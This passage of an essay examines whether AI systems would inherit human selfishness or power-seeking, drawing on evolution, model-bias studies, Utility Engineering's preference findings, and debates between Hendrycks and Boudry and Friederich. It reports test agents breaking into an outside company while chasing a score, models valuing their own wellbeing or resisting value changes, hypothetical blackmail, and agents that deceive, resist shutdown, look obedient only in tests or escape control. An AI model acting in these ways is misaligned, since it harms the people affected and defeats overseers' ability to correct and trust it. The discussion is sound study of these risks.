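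One commenter replied that the moths' colour changed because survival required it, so survival is closer to what selection favoured than any colour is. The commenter added that a drive can stay the same while its results change. For example, a machine might please people only because they can switch it off. If they lost that ability, the same drive could lead it to treat them very differently.

In response, Sotala accepted a weak version of the argument from evolution, that a trained disposition may have different results in new conditions, whatever its designers intended. He rejected the strong version, that the results will probably be so different that the designers wouldn't recognise their goal. The commenter thought the weak version was enough to justify alarm.

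The evidence from evolution supports the weak version. Whether that is enough depends on the kind of error the machine makes. As the example of the woman's land showed, people may lose little of what they value if the machine's target is slightly wrong, but they may lose all of it if the target leaves something out. We can't learn from human history which kind of error a particular training method will produce.

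METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents that broke into an outside company during a test seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored. A score is a proxy for doing a task well, so this looks more like the first kind of failure than like a human desire for power. It doesn't show that the agents valued the score for its own sake.

### What do language models copy from people?

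Language models learn from the writing of people who favour their own groups, so they may copy that bias. Tiancheng Hu and colleagues tested 77 models for this in a study first published in December 2024. They generated about 2,000 sentences from each model, some beginning "We are" and others "They are", and classified them as positive, negative or neutral. The odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher after "We are", and the odds of a negative one were 115% higher after "They are". For example, if 40% of the "They are" sentences were positive, 93% higher odds would mean that about 56% of the "We are" sentences were positive.

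Nearly all the models trained only to predict text showed this bias, but further training as assistants had removed it from many others. The bias grew when the researchers trained models on posts by American political partisans, and shrank when they selected the training text carefully. These results are good evidence that the bias comes from human writing. But a model that writes something unkind after "They are" isn't defending a group it belongs to, and may only be predicting what a person would write.

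Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared the moral decisions of language models with those of people in a 2025 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Their first study used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than the people in dilemmas that set a person's own interests against the common good. When the choice was whether to break a moral rule for a better result, the models showed a stronger bias than people towards doing nothing, known as omission bias.

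A second study, with 474 people, found that most of the models also tended to answer "no", however the question was worded. A model with this bias might answer "no" when someone asks whether to report a colleague, and "no" again when asked whether to keep quiet about the same colleague. The people didn't show this bias. A third study, with 491 people and everyday dilemmas from Reddit, found both biases again.

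In a fourth study, the researchers compared models with and without the additional training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. They concluded that this training was the likely source of the biases. If so, developers' training can produce or strengthen a bias, such as omission bias, that looks inherited from humans. This may have happened because "no" was a safe answer in many of the training examples, though the study doesn't establish that. Newer, much more capable models may behave differently.

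### Do models prefer power?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied whether 23 models would choose power for themselves, which neither of the studies above examined. They wrote descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then asked each model to choose between pairs of outcomes, and reversed the order of the options to account for any tendency to pick the first.

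To test whether the choices were consistent, they fitted a statistical model that gives each outcome x an average value μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has an average value 1 point above y and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. This formula predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. The largest models also rarely contradicted themselves by preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. This happened in fewer than 1% of the groups of three that the researchers sampled.

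The researchers then rated outcomes by how much power they would give an AI and compared the ratings with the models' preferences. Models moderately favoured non-coercive power, regardless of their general ability. More capable models tended to oppose coercive power strongly, though some still favoured it.

For outcomes in which an AI was copied, the researchers multiplied the benefit to its reproduction by how similar the copies were to it. This resembles the left side of Hamilton's rule, with similarity in place of relatedness. Models moderately favoured these outcomes too. Larger models were more opposed to futures in which their preferences were reversed, but Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that current models resist changes to their values.

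Some of the other preferences are difficult to explain as copies of human loyalty. In the preferences of GPT-4o, a 2024 model from the American company OpenAI, one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives, and the model's own wellbeing was worth more than a middle-class American's. A model that had simply absorbed American patriotism would be unlikely to rank American lives so low.

These results come from models' answers when they had to choose between sentences. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option that ranked highest in their forced choices just over 60% of the time. The measured values are therefore somewhat related to what models write freely, but the study doesn't show what an agent would do if it had the chance to take power.

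### Values without a drive to dominate

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) thinks language models can absorb human values without the drives that make some people dangerous. Living things have to take in food and repair themselves or they die, so selection gave them a drive to survive. They also compete for resources, which explains why many social animals try to dominate each other. A language model doesn't maintain itself. If its data centre lost power, the model would stop, and people would have to restore the supply.

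He accepts that a kind of selection acts on AI, but says it favours systems that satisfy their users, which should make AI submissive rather than selfish. He acknowledges that submission is dangerous too, since chatbots that agree with everything have encouraged delusions and even suicide.

In his view, models learn from text what people value as well as what they know. A model that has to complete "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly choose a word such as "wrong". If someone asks it to maximise paperclip production, it won't suggest using human bodies as material, because nothing it has learned makes that a plausible step.

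Heylighen also doubts that a machine could pursue one goal by removing every obstacle to it. Even chess, with about 30 moves available at each of 60 turns, has about 30⁶⁰, or 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences, far more than any computer could check. A list of everything that might interfere with a paperclip factory, from termites to earthquakes, would never end. He concludes that a capable mind needs many partial values to judge what is relevant. These values also moderate one another, much as Turchin says human desires do.

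This is a good argument against a machine that calculates everything, but it is weaker against one that seeks power the way people do. Dictators dealt with the few obstacles that seemed most important, without listing every possible one, and a machine that judges relevance well could do the same.

Human writing is also less wholesome than Heylighen suggests. It includes war memoirs, crime novels and manuals of political intrigue, and in some contexts a threat is the most plausible next sentence. He accepts that a model might try to save a user's job by blackmailing the user's boss, and that developers need to train it not to. He also accepts that machines can exploit loopholes in their rewards. The agents in METR's report are a similar problem for his argument. Breaking into a company doesn't require a drive to survive, but learned human values were supposed to make such a step implausible.

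In *Human Values Are Contingent*, Yudkowsky and Soares question whether learning about human kindness would make a machine kind. They suggest that our ancestors predicted other people partly by using their own brains as a template, which may be why people wince when they see a rock fall on someone else's toe. A language model doesn't start with a human body or brain, so it has to learn about human pain from data. It could become very good at predicting what a sympathetic person would write without acquiring the sympathy. Their account of how empathy evolved is a guess, as they admit, but the distinction between predicting sympathy and having it is sound. Good answers to moral questions are evidence that a model knows what people value, but weaker evidence of how it would act if it had great power.

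### Would competition make machines selfish?

Even if machines start without selfish drives, competition might give them some. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety and one of Mazeika's co-authors, argued in 2023 that natural selection will act on AI systems. Such selection requires only that the systems vary, that new ones resemble earlier ones, and that some kinds spread more than others. Companies under pressure might prefer an agent that breaks the law without getting caught to one that always obeys it. Agents that deceive people or make themselves hard to switch off might also spread.

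If 1% of the agents in use were willing to cut corners, and each new release increased their numbers by half relative to honest agents, they would be as common as honest agents after about 11 releases. This growth rate is hypothetical, but at a similar rate people would have little time to notice the trend and reverse it.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that dogs also meet Hendrycks's three conditions. Dogs vary, inherit traits and leave different numbers of puppies, yet breeders made many of them gentle and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. Undirected selection tends to produce selfishness, but when people decide which animals to breed or which machines to copy, the result depends on what those people want. AI development also differs from ordinary evolution because engineers borrow ideas from rival systems and can redesign a system in one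 large step.

Hendrycks might answer that an intelligent machine could hide its selfishness from the people selecting it. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish machine might, but say this answer assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. For natural selection to be the cause, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without the designers ever managing to reverse it.

They note that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe". Some breeders wanted vicious dogs, and armies may want deadly machines. A passage they quote from Charles Darwin points to another problem: "Man can act only on external and visible characters". Breeders who liked flat faces produced bulldogs that struggle to breathe. Similarly, AI developers reward the behaviour they can see, so they may get machines that flatter or that only look obedient during tests.

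A machine that is useful to its user may be bad for everyone else, just as the official's building contract helped his brother but harmed strangers. Customers who choose the most effective agent may not know or care what it does to other people. Hendrycks's worry about competition therefore applies even if machines don't become selfish, because loyal ones could do similar harm for selfish owners.

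Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that blind selection could favour the most ruthless AI systems in one situation, where systems copy themselves without supervision and compete for money and computing time. Such systems would be like domestic animals that had gone feral. If a system escaped human control but planned its own successors, Boudry and Friederich think the planning wouldn't be blind, so it need not favour selfishness in the same way. But the planning would serve whatever aims the system already had, including any proxies it had acquired in training.
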